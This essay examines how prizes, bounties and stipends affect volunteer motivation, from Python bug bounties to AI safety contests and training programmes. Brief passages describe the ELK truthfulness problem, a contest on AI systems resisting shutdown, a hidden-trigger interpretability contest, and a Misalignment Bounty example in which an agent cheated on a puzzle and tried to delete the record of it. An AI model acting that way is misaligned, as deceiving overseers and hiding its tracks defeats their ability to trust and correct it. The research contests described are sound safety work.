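*Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on how paying some contributors affects their unpaid colleagues. It covers Python, a programming language that relies on a small team of maintainers and a much larger number of occasional contributors. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne began offering $500 to $5,000 to the first person to report an unknown security flaw in Python. The maintainers judge the reports, so they do not claim the bounties themselves.

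Zhou and colleagues compared Python's maintainers with those of Java, which was not part of the scheme, using records from January 2012 to December 2019. After the bounties began, Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs than the comparison with Java would predict. They also proposed fewer improvements to the language, although the bounties did not cover improvements. The quality of their reports did not change significantly.

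The fall in maintainers' bug reports need not be a bad sign, because outsiders were also searching for flaws and left them fewer to find. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the scheme made Python more secure. The drop in proposed improvements is more worrying, because outsiders did not make up for it. If the maintainers had handed the search for bugs to outsiders and spent the time on other work, they should have proposed more improvements.

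Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the maintainers were learning less. People hunting for bugs look at parts of the code they don't usually work on, and they notice other possible improvements there. One maintainer told the researchers that reporting a bug is "a process to learn the details of the behavior". Competition from paid outsiders might also have made maintainers feel less capable or less free, as self-determination theory would predict, but the researchers found no sign that the maintainers had lost interest in Python.

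If that explanation is right, the bounty reduced unpaid work without reducing anyone's motivation. The harm would not count as crowding out, and a survey about enjoyment or fairness would not detect it. The same could happen if a prize encouraged newcomers to test a safety tool that its volunteer developers had previously tested themselves.

An important weakness of the study is that it compares only two communities. Anything else that happened to Python but not to Java after November 2013 could look like an effect of the bounties. Zhou and colleagues allowed for new releases and each language's popularity, and checked several other explanations, but they had less than two years of records from before the scheme.

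If the effect is real, even a small one could matter, because a few people do much of the work. By the end of 2019, the average maintainer had filed 57 reports of bugs or possible improvements. Of the 9,668 outsiders who had filed any, 78 percent had filed exactly one.

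## Prizes for AI alignment research

Most AI safety contests are open to anyone, so volunteers compete with salaried researchers for the same money. Organisers usually publish the number of entries and the payouts, but we can learn little from these figures about whether a prize changed anyone's motivation.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about AI alignment, or ensuring that AI smarter than humans has goals that match humanity's. The researcher Paul Christiano funded the prize and had the final say on the winners. Entries could be any length, but authors had to first publish them online during the two-month contest. Under the rules, the judging was subjective. When a reader who already worked on alignment for a living asked whether to enter, the organisers replied that they did not want to exclude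 experts.

The contest ran for four rounds.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Paid out | Entries per month | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about 20 | about $370 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | 15 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | 5 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | 2 | $2,000 |

In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the first round a success and tripled the planned payout. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev counted participants rather than entries, so people who submitted several pieces may account for part of the drop from 37 to 12. But the drop is too large for that to be the main explanation. In *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended the contest because participation had slowed from round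 to round.

In the comments, one organiser gave several reasons. The prize offered little money or prestige, and the early rounds had benefited from novelty. A contest with fewer entries also carries less prestige, so it attracts even fewer. Running the prize mainly required the organisers' time, and working on a project that wasn't growing was no fun.

Low pay and low prestige can't explain the decline on their own, because the first round offered no more pay or prestige. The organiser also thought that people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous. That is too strong as a general claim, since a good chance at part of $1,000 added about nine hours of work per person in the TopCoder experiment.

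A backlog of unpublished ideas fits the early rounds better. One first-round entrant had been putting off a blog post and thanked the organisers for prompting it, and another had been thinking about an idea for months. Once people had written up such ideas, they would have fewer left to submit to a new round a few months later, even if the field had not run out of ideas.

Weak publicity probably contributed as well. Before the second deadline, the organisers wrote that they were receiving entries more slowly than in the first round and had not made it clear enough that the contest was continuing. One reader had stopped thinking about the prize until they saw the post announcing its end. Without figures on how many people heard about each round, it's hard to separate the effect of poor publicity from that of fading novelty.

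Another participant estimated that the first contest drew about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research, and that they gave up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. This participant felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation. They evidently had other reasons to continue, which the contest did not remove.

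Crowding out fits less well than these explanations. If offering money had in itself put people off, motivation should have fallen from the start rather than after two busy rounds. A gradual loss of motivation would fit the timing, but there is no direct sign of one. Scott Garrabrant won prizes in the first, second and fourth rounds, and Vanessa Kosoy in the first three. Their repeat participation is only weak evidence against a gradual loss, because winners are the people least likely to become discouraged, and most of them seem to have had jobs or funding that left time for the work.

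Entry counts cannot measure motivation, because people may stop entering while doing more research than before, or may enter posts they would have written anyway. A short blog post and a 67-page paper also each count as one entry. To detect crowding out, the organisers would have had to track how much alignment work entrants did before, during and after the contest, and compare them with similar people who had never heard of it.

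### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, ran a contest on a single question about a model that may have information the people questioning it lack.

Suppose a model predicts what a security camera's feed will show next. It may have detected that the feed is fake, while a person watching sees nothing wrong. People who want the model to answer truthfully reward the answers that look right to them, but this could teach it to report either what it has detected or what a person watching the feed would believe. Both kinds of model get the same reward whenever people can check the answer, so, as *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, the training doesn't favor the truthful one. The contest was for training methods that would reliably produce the truthful kind.

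Entrants could win money from ARC without solving the whole problem. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the situations that had defeated earlier ideas and offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all of them, even if ARC then thought of a new one that defeated it. A proposal that ARC hadn't considered could earn up to $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants could also win money for finding a new way to defeat a proposal or for clarifying the problem. An idea did not have to be new to ARC to win a prize, because one aim was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

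ARC offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on track, and it encouraged questions "no matter how 'dumb' they are". Under self-determination theory, this kind of feedback should support motivation, because it tells newcomers how they are doing before they have spent weeks on an idea. However, the contest got harder as it went on, because later entries also had to deal with each new counterexample ARC published.

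ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16 percent of proposals won a main prize, close to the 17 percent that won anything in the AI Alignment Prize. Early entrants did better. According to ARC's *ELK first round contest winners*, 8 of the first 25 people to submit shared $70,000.

The average payout was about $1,400 per proposal. Holden Karnofsky estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000, but was ineligible as a member of ARC's board. If that amount of time was typical, the payout came to roughly $46 to $70 an hour, well above a token payment for a student. But the estimate comes from one unusually successful entrant, and a beginner with poorer odds would have expected less. Karnofsky also wrote that a good amount of the time had felt like leisure, which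 suggests that the problem was interesting enough to attract some work without money.

The larger prizes may explain only some of the 197 entries, because the contest also had a definite question, a detailed report to start from and quick feedback. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, its main purpose was to find people ARC might hire, so some entrants may have cared more about a job than the cash.

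### Harmful tasks and shutdown problems

Later in 2022, entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how they submitted datasets of at least 300 examples, which the organisers then tried on models the entrants could not test themselves. In one winning task, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models more often ignored the instruction and wrote "fonder".

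The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded 11 third prizes and no others, because no entry met the criteria for a higher prize. The advertised pool of $250,000 was about $2,500 for each of the 99 submissions, but the organisers paid an average of $556. An hourly rate calculated from the advertised pool would therefore be too high.

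Submissions to the Inverse Scaling Prize held steady, with 50 in the first round and 49 in the second, unlike those to the AI Alignment Prize. One likely reason is that entrants could use feedback from the first round to improve and resubmit their work. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the final winners, reports just over 80 unique submissions, so the total of 99 includes some repeats.

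The winning datasets became public, and other researchers soon found that some of the trends reversed. Google researchers tested four first-round winners and found that performance on two of them worsened as models grew, then improved again. A commenter on *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* noted that OpenAI reported a score of about 100 percent for GPT-4 on one of these tasks, though it was unclear whether the company had deliberately trained the model to avoid the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues think the tasks helped researchers discover that such trends can reverse, so the datasets were useful even when the original trend did not last.

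AI Alignment Awards ran two contests, one on AI systems that learn unintended goals and one on designing systems that don't resist being switched off. It advertised prizes of up to $100,000, but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the second contest with a $75,000 grant.

From 118 submissions, the judges awarded seven final prizes, worth $61,000 in total, and a handful of $1,000 honourable mentions. The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for two theorems about why useful agents tend to resist or seek shutdown, along with a proposed solution that Thornley intended to keep investigating. The judges gave some awards more for understanding than for results. One judge, John Wentworth, wrote that an $11,000 proposal "isn't particularly promising", but praised the understanding it showed of part of the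 problem.

Another prize went to a paper on using language models to write tests for other models. One of its authors, Ethan Perez, also worked at Anthropic, and the team had generated 154 datasets. Researchers with that much finished work would probably have published it without a contest.

### Paying for work already under way

The same issue had caused a dispute at the AI Alignment Prize. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize in the second round for a paper. A reader commenting on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already in progress if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

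A commenter, apparently Christiano, argued for rewarding good work whether or not the prize had prompted it. The long-term goal was for people doing high-quality alignment research to have plenty of money. The commenter argued that paying only for work the prize had prompted would leave that money with the funder and push every winner to make it look plausible that the prize had made the difference. The commenter already wished there were less social pressure of this kind, and another commenter agreed that it was "a net harm for motivation".

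Nobody has tested that claim on alignment researchers, but it fits the theories of crowding out. To qualify, a volunteer would have to argue that they would not have done the work without the money. Someone who says this may look less devoted to the cause, the damage to image that Bénabou and Tirole describe. They may also start to believe it, as the overjustification hypothesis predicts. A rule meant to avoid wasting money could therefore encourage volunteers to see their work as paid labour.

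Other commenters thought a prize could raise the prestige of alignment research even if the winners had never heard of the prize, as long as people trusted the judges to pick the most useful work. But a reader of the final announcement said they had become much less interested because the prize seemed meant to reward the best recent work rather than to bring about new research. Paying for finished work may therefore protect the winners' motivation but give volunteers less reason to enter.

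The two aims are easier to reconcile if a prize runs for several years. One commenter argued that researchers would start six-month projects only if they trusted that the prize would still exist when they finished. Rewarding established researchers at first would show newcomers that good work reliably earns money. The AI Alignment Prize lasted little more than a year, which may have been too short for anyone to plan around it. Another commenter proposed separate prizes for prestige and for funding, with the funding prize reduced by any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work.

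Some of the winning work seems to have depended on the contest. Garrabrant said that a winning post would probably have stayed in a draft folder. Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out a research agenda, and without the prize would probably have written it much later or not at all. In 2023, ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to that agenda. For both the post and the essay, the contest seems to have persuaded someone to write up and publish ideas they already had. This is a smaller effect than persuading them to start doing research, but it can still be valuable.

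A funder can also openly reward work that is already finished. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its 2023 contest for essays on AI risk, it gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for an existing study, so it did not have to claim that the award had prompted the work.

### Bounties for a specified product

A bounty pays for something the organiser has described in advance. METR, which tests whether AI models could become dangerous, offered bounties for tasks it could use in those tests. In March 2024, it worked with Apart Research on a weekend event where people could write these tasks. For example, a model might have to set up a system that watches a shop's website and sends an alert when a computer chip is back in stock.

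METR paid $20 for a good task idea and $200 for a good specification, which it expected to take 2 to 6 hours. For a working version of the task, it paid three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, plus a bonus. Someone could earn up to $4,500 for a task that would take a software engineer 10 hours, although METR thought building it might take only 6 to 12 hours, not counting quality checks.

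The specification paid $33 to $100 an hour if METR accepted it. A successful implementation could pay several times more. The $20 reward for an idea was small, but an idea required little work.

An entrant in a contest for the best idea has to guess how good everyone else's entries will be, but someone writing tasks for METR mainly had to meet a published standard and could submit several tasks. Another person's good task didn't make theirs worthless, so volunteers had less reason to give up when they saw a professional's polished entry. The drawback was that METR's payment rose with the time a professional would need to complete the task, which gave people a reason to make tasks longer than necessary. This is one reason METR also needed quality checks.

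SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, fell between the two types. It asked for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, but gave its $250,000 to the best benchmarks rather than to all that met a standard. Three entries won $50,000 each.

### Contests since 2025

Palisade Research's Misalignment Bounty was closer to a prize than a bounty. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes how the organisation asked for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that people had not intended. Submissions had to meet several subjective criteria, including novelty and the potential to spread widely online, and only nine won money. In one winning example, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating.

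The table compares its payouts with those of the earlier contests.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Paid out | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, all rounds | about 100 | 17 | $60,000 | about $600 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $556 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | about 12 | about $66,000 | about $560 |
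| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | 9 | $3,750 | $13 |

Palisade's contest drew the most entries and paid by far the least. If a submission took ten hours, the pay was a token $1.30 or so an hour. Small prizes evidently do not stop people from entering a contest. But Palisade's entrants could experiment with an agent and see at once whether it misbehaved, which may be more fun than theoretical work and takes less background knowledge. We also can't tell from the number of entries whether more people would have taken part for no money.

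A competition to evaluate the safety of OpenAI's gpt-oss models drew even more interest. ndurner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it received more than 600 submissions despite slim odds of winning.

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) argues for such contests. Prizes let a funder pay only for work that has proved valuable, which is especially useful when nobody can predict who will succeed. They work best when judges can easily verify a solution, so OscarD favours prizes for devices that could verify how companies use their AI chips, and for systems that catch a misbehaving model in a standard test. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel organised a similar $50,000 competition in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Entrants had to find a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in a model. OscarD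 is more doubtful about prizes for alignment theory and policy, where judging takes a lot of expert time and is partly a matter of opinion.

One argument against prizes is that they shift the risk to entrants. If each of Palisade's 295 submissions took ten hours, people spent nearly 3,000 hours competing for $3,750. The organiser pays little, but entrants might have achieved more by spending that time elsewhere. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, raised the same concern in a quick 2022 study of very large alignment prizes and suggested that salaries might buy more sustained work. It also doubted that cash reliably creates prestige, or that people attracted mainly by money would be the best researchers.

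These objections apply most strongly to large contests for theoretical ideas. When a problem is clear and testable, volunteers can tell early whether they are making progress, and even a losing entry may teach them something or help them find a job. A contest for the best essay on alignment gives them fewer signs of progress. After hearing from entrants, one of the AI Alignment Prize's organisers concluded that beginners needed gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes prize, and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

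### Entries written with AI

There is no good evidence yet on whether AI-written entries have changed the number of submissions to AI safety contests. The 2025 contests attracted more entries than earlier ones. AI may have made entries easier to write, but interest in AI safety had also grown and the tasks were different. The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest received 197 proposals in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so a large number of entries doesn't by itself indicate AI writing.

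At least one contest has used AI for part of its judging. Turtayev and colleagues ran every submission with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, used a language model to look for genuine misbehaviour in the records, and then had people analyse the examples and choose the winners. The language model screened the agent's behaviour and did not check whether a person had written the submission. OscarD expects that more advanced AI could later save expert judges' time, which the AI Alignment Prize's organisers considered the main burden of running their contest.

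If AI makes entries easier to write before it makes them easier to judge, contests for the best idea will have the most trouble, because someone has to read each plausible essay to see whether it contains anything new. A bounty with an automatic test can reject most bad entries without a reader. Entry counts would also become an even worse measure of effort, since a submission that once took a volunteer a weekend might take an hour.

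## Stipends and sprint prizes in AI safety programmes

Open contests tend to pay only the winners, because the organiser usually doesn't know who is working on an entry until they submit it. A programme that enrols people at the start can pay everyone who takes part. Four well-known programmes for newcomers to AI safety research differ greatly in how far they do this.

### What the programmes ask and pay

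Apart Research runs weekend-long sprints and pays the best teams. It offered $2,000 in cash at the early 2026 sprint described earlier. A bigger sprint in November 2025 had more than 1,000 participants and more than $20,000 in prizes.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches newcomers with experienced mentors for three months of remote, part-time work. In 2025, *Mentor* described it as a volunteer programme. For the round that began in February 2026, SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lists prizes for the best posters and talks but no stipend. The previous year's prizes totalled $7,000.

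AI Safety Camp also lasts three months, and its participants work online in teams. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, co-organiser Remmelt Ellen set out stipends of $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per research lead, but only for people who said the money would help their work. The camp had no money for stipends when it invited people to lead projects in its January to April 2026 edition.

MATS is a full-time programme, mostly in Berkeley and London, in which each fellow does research under a mentor. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week for the 12 weeks from January 2027, plus travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners.

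The table converts these sums into implied hourly rates, assuming 20 hours for a sprint and 10 hours a week for 13 weeks at SPAR and AI Safety Camp.

| Programme | Hours | Cash per person | Implied hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research sprint, early 2026 | 20 | under $4 | under 20 cents |
| Apart Research sprint, November 2025 | 20 | about $20 | about $1 |
| SPAR | 130 | about $23 | about 17 cents |
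| AI Safety Camp, team member with a stipend | 130 | $1,000 | $7.70 |
| AI Safety Camp, research lead with a stipend | 130 | $1,500 | $11.50 |
| AI Safety Camp, no stipend | 130 | nothing | nothing |
| MATS, from January 2027 | 480 | $19,200 | $40 |

The first three rows are averages, and most people in those programmes win nothing. The SPAR figure assumes that the whole $7,000 went to one round of 309 mentees, the number that Kairos, which runs SPAR, gives for autumn 2025. Mentees can choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, and the average rate falls from about 35 cents an hour at 5 hours to about 9 cents at 20. AI Safety Camp requires leads to work at least 10 hours a week, and a lead who works 20 earns less than $6 an hour.

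MATS pays far more than the others, but even $40 an hour is modest for skilled technical work. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a separate MATS residency, for researchers pursuing their own long-term projects, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year. The bottom of that range is about $75 an hour.

All four programmes also help with research costs. Apart Research says its partners give each sprint team $400 of free computing, or about $133 a person for a team of three, many times the average prize. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* offers mentors funding for computing and software where they need it. The budget for the next AI Safety Camp edition includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but does not mention stipends. MATS says its fellows on technical projects get a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month.

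A computing budget is less likely than cash to crowd out motivation. Volunteers can't spend it on rent, so it is hard to mistake for a low wage. It also lets them run experiments they could not otherwise afford, which should make them feel more capable.

### Attendance, reports and follow-on work

*Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a three-day Apart Research sprint that September, which had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. At the Bogotá hub earlier that year, 25 of the 33 people who arrived (76 percent) submitted a total of 11 reports. If the September teams were the same size, the 234 entries came from about 530 people, or 55 percent of sign-ups.

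The September participants were not necessarily less persistent. They were counted from when they filled in an online form, which takes a few minutes, whereas the Bogotá organiser counted participants after they had given up a Friday evening. In Bogotá, 179 people had applied. To find out whether a prize helps people finish, an organiser would need to count from the same point each time, such as the first evening.

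Apart Research's totals have also changed in a way that is hard to interpret. In November 2025, it counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. Its *About* page now lists more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects. That is roughly one report for every ten participants up to November 2025, and one project for every three participants since then.

Submissions to Apart Research's sprints may have increased because more people are finishing, teams are getting smaller, or Apart has changed what it counts. AI has also made reports quicker to write. An organiser who had doubled the prize money in late 2025 would have seen submissions rise sharply, but couldn't have told how much of the increase came from the money.

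#### Who continues after a sprint

The most promising sprint teams can go on to the Studio, a four- to six-week programme, and then to a four- to six-month fellowship. Between December 2024 and November 2025, 45 sprint participants entered the Studio. By the end of that period, 105 people had been fellows, and Apart Research knew of 30 who had found positions at other organisations.

These numbers are small compared with 5,000 participants, but they are poor evidence about persistence. Apart Research drops most people after the sprint to concentrate on the best projects, and in late 2025 it had more qualified applicants than it could support. The number of people in the Studio therefore depends on the number of places. Apart Research's records would look the same whether someone it turned down gave up or joined SPAR the next month. It also says it has kept limited data on participants at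 local sites.

The Bogotá organiser tried to keep people involved with a reunion picnic, individual conversations and daily messages about opportunities. People wanted to continue, but the organiser was a volunteer with a full-time job and could not keep up with them. If half of a group like this stopped taking part, the lack of an organiser for the next project would be at least as plausible a cause as the prize.

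### What participants hope to get

While the Bogotá participants praised their teammates and topics, participants in the longer programmes often mention their careers. SPAR quotes one mentee who called the programme "the best place for anyone to get involved" and another who described it as a foot in the door for people moving into research. A commenter on Ellen's fundraising page went from a law degree to a job in AI governance through AI Safety Camp. SPAR lists prizes last among its six reasons to apply.

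Testimonials come from people the programme helped and its staff chose to quote, so they show what participants can gain rather than what most of them wanted. Answers given at sign-up would be better evidence because nobody has won or lost yet. The form for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) includes the question "Why are you joining?" But answering is optional, and because people give their names on the same form, someone who came mainly for the prize might prefer to write about reducing risks from AI.

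A career is an external reward too, and for many participants it must be worth far more than the cash. If someone values a job in the field at $50,000, a 0.6 percent chance of getting one (30 placements among 5,000 participants) would be worth $300, compared with an average prize of $4 to $20. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some of the 30 would have found a job anyway, other participants may have found jobs that Apart Research never heard about, and a strong researcher has a better chance than average.

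If participants already see a sprint partly as a way to impress employers, $2,000 in prizes probably won't change their view of it much. That makes crowding out less likely than among charity collectors, who had nothing to gain from collecting. But career hopes could also displace interest in the work. A participant who wants to impress an employer may choose a fashionable topic over a more useful one, even when there is no prize.

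### The MATS stipend cut

MATS paid a stipend of $40 an hour for its eight-week programme in summer 2023, then asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for full-time work. Of those surveyed, 35 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. The others would have needed an average of $3,486 a month, or about $22 an hour.

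MATS and AI Safety Support, which then paid the stipends, set the rate at $30 an hour for winter 2023–24. That was enough for 85 percent of the surveyed alumni and more than comparable academic programmes paid. The saving compared with $40 an hour let MATS accept about 18 more people, in a group of 63. This is roughly as expected, because 63 stipends at $30 an hour cost about the same as 47 at $40.

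#### The people a survey of alumni leaves out

MATS recognised a survivorship problem, because its alumni could not include anyone who had found the stipend too low to join. Suppose 100 suitable people hear about a programme paying $40 an hour. Twenty need more than that, and the other 80 join. If the organisers later survey these 80 and find that 85 percent would accept $30, the lower rate is enough for 68 of the original 100, rather than 85.

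The survey is more useful for judging the cut. In this example, the cut loses 12 of the 80 people who would have joined at $40, the 15 percent that the survey found. But the alumni answered after learning how valuable the programme was to them. Applicants who don't yet know that will probably want more money, so the real loss could well exceed 15 percent.

Survivorship would be a problem at any stipend, as MATS argued, but a lower stipend makes it worse because it keeps more people away. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. The true number could be much larger, since people who decide against applying rarely write to explain why.

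Whether the cut was worthwhile depends on which applicants it deterred. MATS had 429 applicants and accepted 15 percent of them, so it could easily fill the extra places. But it expected most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people. An experienced engineer with a good salary is more likely than a student to turn down $30 an hour, and losing one such engineer might matter more than gaining several other participants.

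#### Why some would have come for nothing

MATS asked some of the alumni who had given low figures to explain them. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. Some expected low pay while changing careers. The answers of the 35 percent therefore reflect their circumstances as well as their devotion. A wealthy applicant with moderate interest could give the same answer as a very committed one.

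One alumnus who would have come without a stipend still thought the stipend was worth paying. They saw it as an honest signal that MATS was "a serious programme that expects to get serious people", rather than recent graduates with nothing else to do. A signal is honest in this sense if it is too expensive for a less serious organiser to copy.

The commenter took the stipend as a sign that the organiser valued participants' time and expected good colleagues to come, which is the opposite of the bad news that Bénabou and Tirole worried a reward could convey. The sum probably matters, because $30 an hour is a substantial expense for the organiser, while a $20 voucher would be weak evidence that they valued anyone's time. A single comment can't show how common this reading is, but it does suggest that a payment can attract even people who don't need it.

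#### Back to $40

MATS offered $15,000 for summer 2026 and $5,000 a month that autumn, both about $31 an hour. The rate returned to $40 for winter 2027, and MATS advertises the same $19,200 for summer 2027. The increase doesn't mean that the cut was a mistake, because MATS was short of money in 2023 and may simply have more now, and $40 buys less after three years of inflation.

The cut also does not test crowding out. Participants who were paid $30 had never earned $40 at MATS, so none of them lost a reward they were used to. MATS also changed other parts of the programme at the same time, including how it managed research and where participants worked.

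Later careers are also hard to interpret. MATS reports that 75 percent of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, which at least rules out substantial stipends usually destroying people's interest. But MATS chooses people who are likely to stay in the field, and many go straight into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. Staying in a paid role also doesn't show that someone would continue as a volunteer.

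People may also leave because they need an income. According to MATS, scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme reported fewer obstacles to a career in AI safety at the end than at the start, but funding had become a bigger obstacle. Someone who returns to a software job when the stipend ends may care as much about AI safety as before, but in a record of who kept doing research, they would look the same as someone whose motivation the stipend had crowded out.

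### Does a stipend secure commitment?

Ellen gives two reasons for AI Safety Camp's stipends. They act as a commitment device, making it harder to back out later, and they let young researchers concentrate on the project without taking side jobs. A volunteer who gains five free hours a week by not taking a side job can do more research even if their motivation stays the same.

The commitment argument is less certain, because it depends on the stipend creating an obligation. If people lose the money when they stop working, they have a clear reason to continue. But in the laboratory studies, payments with such conditions were the ones that reduced interest. Making the stipend more binding may therefore also make it feel more controlling.

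An unconditional stipend might still make participants feel obliged, since many people dislike letting down someone who has paid them. But a participant who is paid $7.70 an hour and could earn more elsewhere might feel they owe little. The evidence from German volunteer instructors is also discouraging, since their raise had no clear effect on whether they stayed.

Chris Leong, an AI Safety Camp participant, commented on Ellen's page that the stipend reduced financial stress and made it easier to focus. But Leong wrote that it was the weekly team meeting that provided accountability, and several times led to work that would otherwise have waited until the next day. Another former research lead, Tristan Williams, thought it was reasonable to doubt whether the stipends made sense, but had no doubt that donors should pay the organisers. Both commented on a fundraising page, where satisfied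 participants are more likely to write.

If meetings are the main thing keeping people committed, paying an organiser to run them could be a better use of money than paying participants. In Ellen's budget, about $70,000 would have paid for three organisers and 35 projects, and the stipends for 40 projects would have cost about $230,000 more.

#### Comparing paid and unpaid editions

AI Safety Camp has run with different amounts of stipend money, but comparing how many people dropped out of each edition would provide little evidence about the effect of the stipends alone.

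AI Safety Camp doesn't pay every participant, even in editions that offer stipends. The budget for the tenth edition put research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. The sums would have covered at most 24 leads and 28 members in low-income countries, and up to 78 others could have received stipends if the camp had had the money. If paid participants dropped out less often, the reason could be that leads are more committed to projects they designed themselves, rather than that stipends kept people in.

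The editions also differed in other ways that might explain any difference in how many people dropped out. Applications for the tenth edition rose by 65 percent while the number of projects rose by only 19 percent, so leads could be choosier about whom they accepted. One of the long-standing organisers took a break before the eleventh edition.

Dropping out isn't always a failure. A mentee quoted by SPAR received an offer for an AI safety job at Google during the programme and started as it ended. If the job had begun a month earlier, SPAR might have recorded a dropout, even though it hopes mentees will get jobs like this. A participant can also attend every meeting to keep a stipend but contribute very little.

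The figures given here for Apart Research, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MATS come from surveys, budgets and counts of participants, not randomised comparisons, so they can't show whether rewards raise or lower volunteers' motivation. An organiser could isolate the effect of a stipend by randomly choosing who gets one from among the people who ask.

### People who cannot work unpaid

Unpaid programmes have no trouble filling their places, so they don't need stipends for that purpose. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications. Among people who applied to only one or two projects, 13 percent got a place.

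Counting applicants doesn't show who didn't apply. A programme that takes ten hours a week for 13 weeks takes 130 hours in total. A student whose parents pay the rent gives up some free time. Someone who would otherwise work those hours at $15 an hour gives up $1,950, and a $1,000 stipend replaces about half of it. A parent may have to pay for childcare. The worker and the parent may care about AI safety as much as the student does.

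A programme that pays nothing selects for savings and spare time as well as dedication, and an organiser can't tell from a full list of participants which of these it has found. Some MATS alumni, for example, would have come for free because they had savings. This complicates the case for using unpaid work to find dedicated people, although that case deserves to be taken seriously because higher pay for health jobs in Uganda put off the most prosocial candidates.

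Being unable to afford unpaid work can also keep people out of paid programmes later. A newcomer who can afford an unpaid SPAR project finishes with research experience and a mentor who can recommend them, both of which help with applications to paid programmes such as MATS. MATS doesn't require previous AI safety experience, but applicants who have it are likely to do better in a competitive selection. Good pay at MATS doesn't help people who missed out on a place because they couldn't afford to do unpaid work first.

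Some of the barriers are cheap to lower. SPAR is remote and lets mentees work as little as five hours a week, which suits people with jobs. Its 309 mentees in autumn 2025 lived in 55 countries, though they may have been better off than most people there. The Bogotá hub spent $306 on travel for people from other cities, housed them at the venue, and served seven meals. The event cost about $104 per participant. A Toronto site for the Apart Research sprint in early 2026 offered coffee and a place to work, but no meals.

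This kind of support differs from a reward because it covers the cost of attending. Someone who receives a bus ticket is no better off than a participant who lives nearby, so neither has much reason to start thinking of the weekend as paid work.

AI Safety Camp compromises by paying only those who say a stipend would help. Volunteers who don't need money stay unpaid, so the stipend can't make their work feel like a badly paid job. This also costs less than paying everyone. But people have to ask for the money, and someone who worries about seeming less committed than their teammates may say they don't need it, then quietly leave when they have to take extra shifts at work.

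When money is short, AI Safety Camp pays research leads before team members in low-income countries, which rewards responsibility but puts some people with greater financial need second. For the 2026 edition, the camp said that if a late grant arrived, it would offer stipends only to participants living in low-income countries. The money would go where $1,000 buys the most, but poor participants in rich countries would get no stipend.

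## Choosing and testing rewards for a sprint or a part-time programme

An organiser with a little money to spend should first decide whether to use it to attract more people, get more reports finished, improve the reports or bring people back, because success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apart Research's January 2026 sprint drew more than 500 people, who submitted 70 projects. If teams had three members each, fewer than half of the participants finished a project. At a Georgia Tech hackathon with about 350 participants, 16 teams entered the AI safety track. Yixiong, who co-directs the university's AI safety student group, considered only six of their projects solid. Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, so entering another took almost no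 extra effort.

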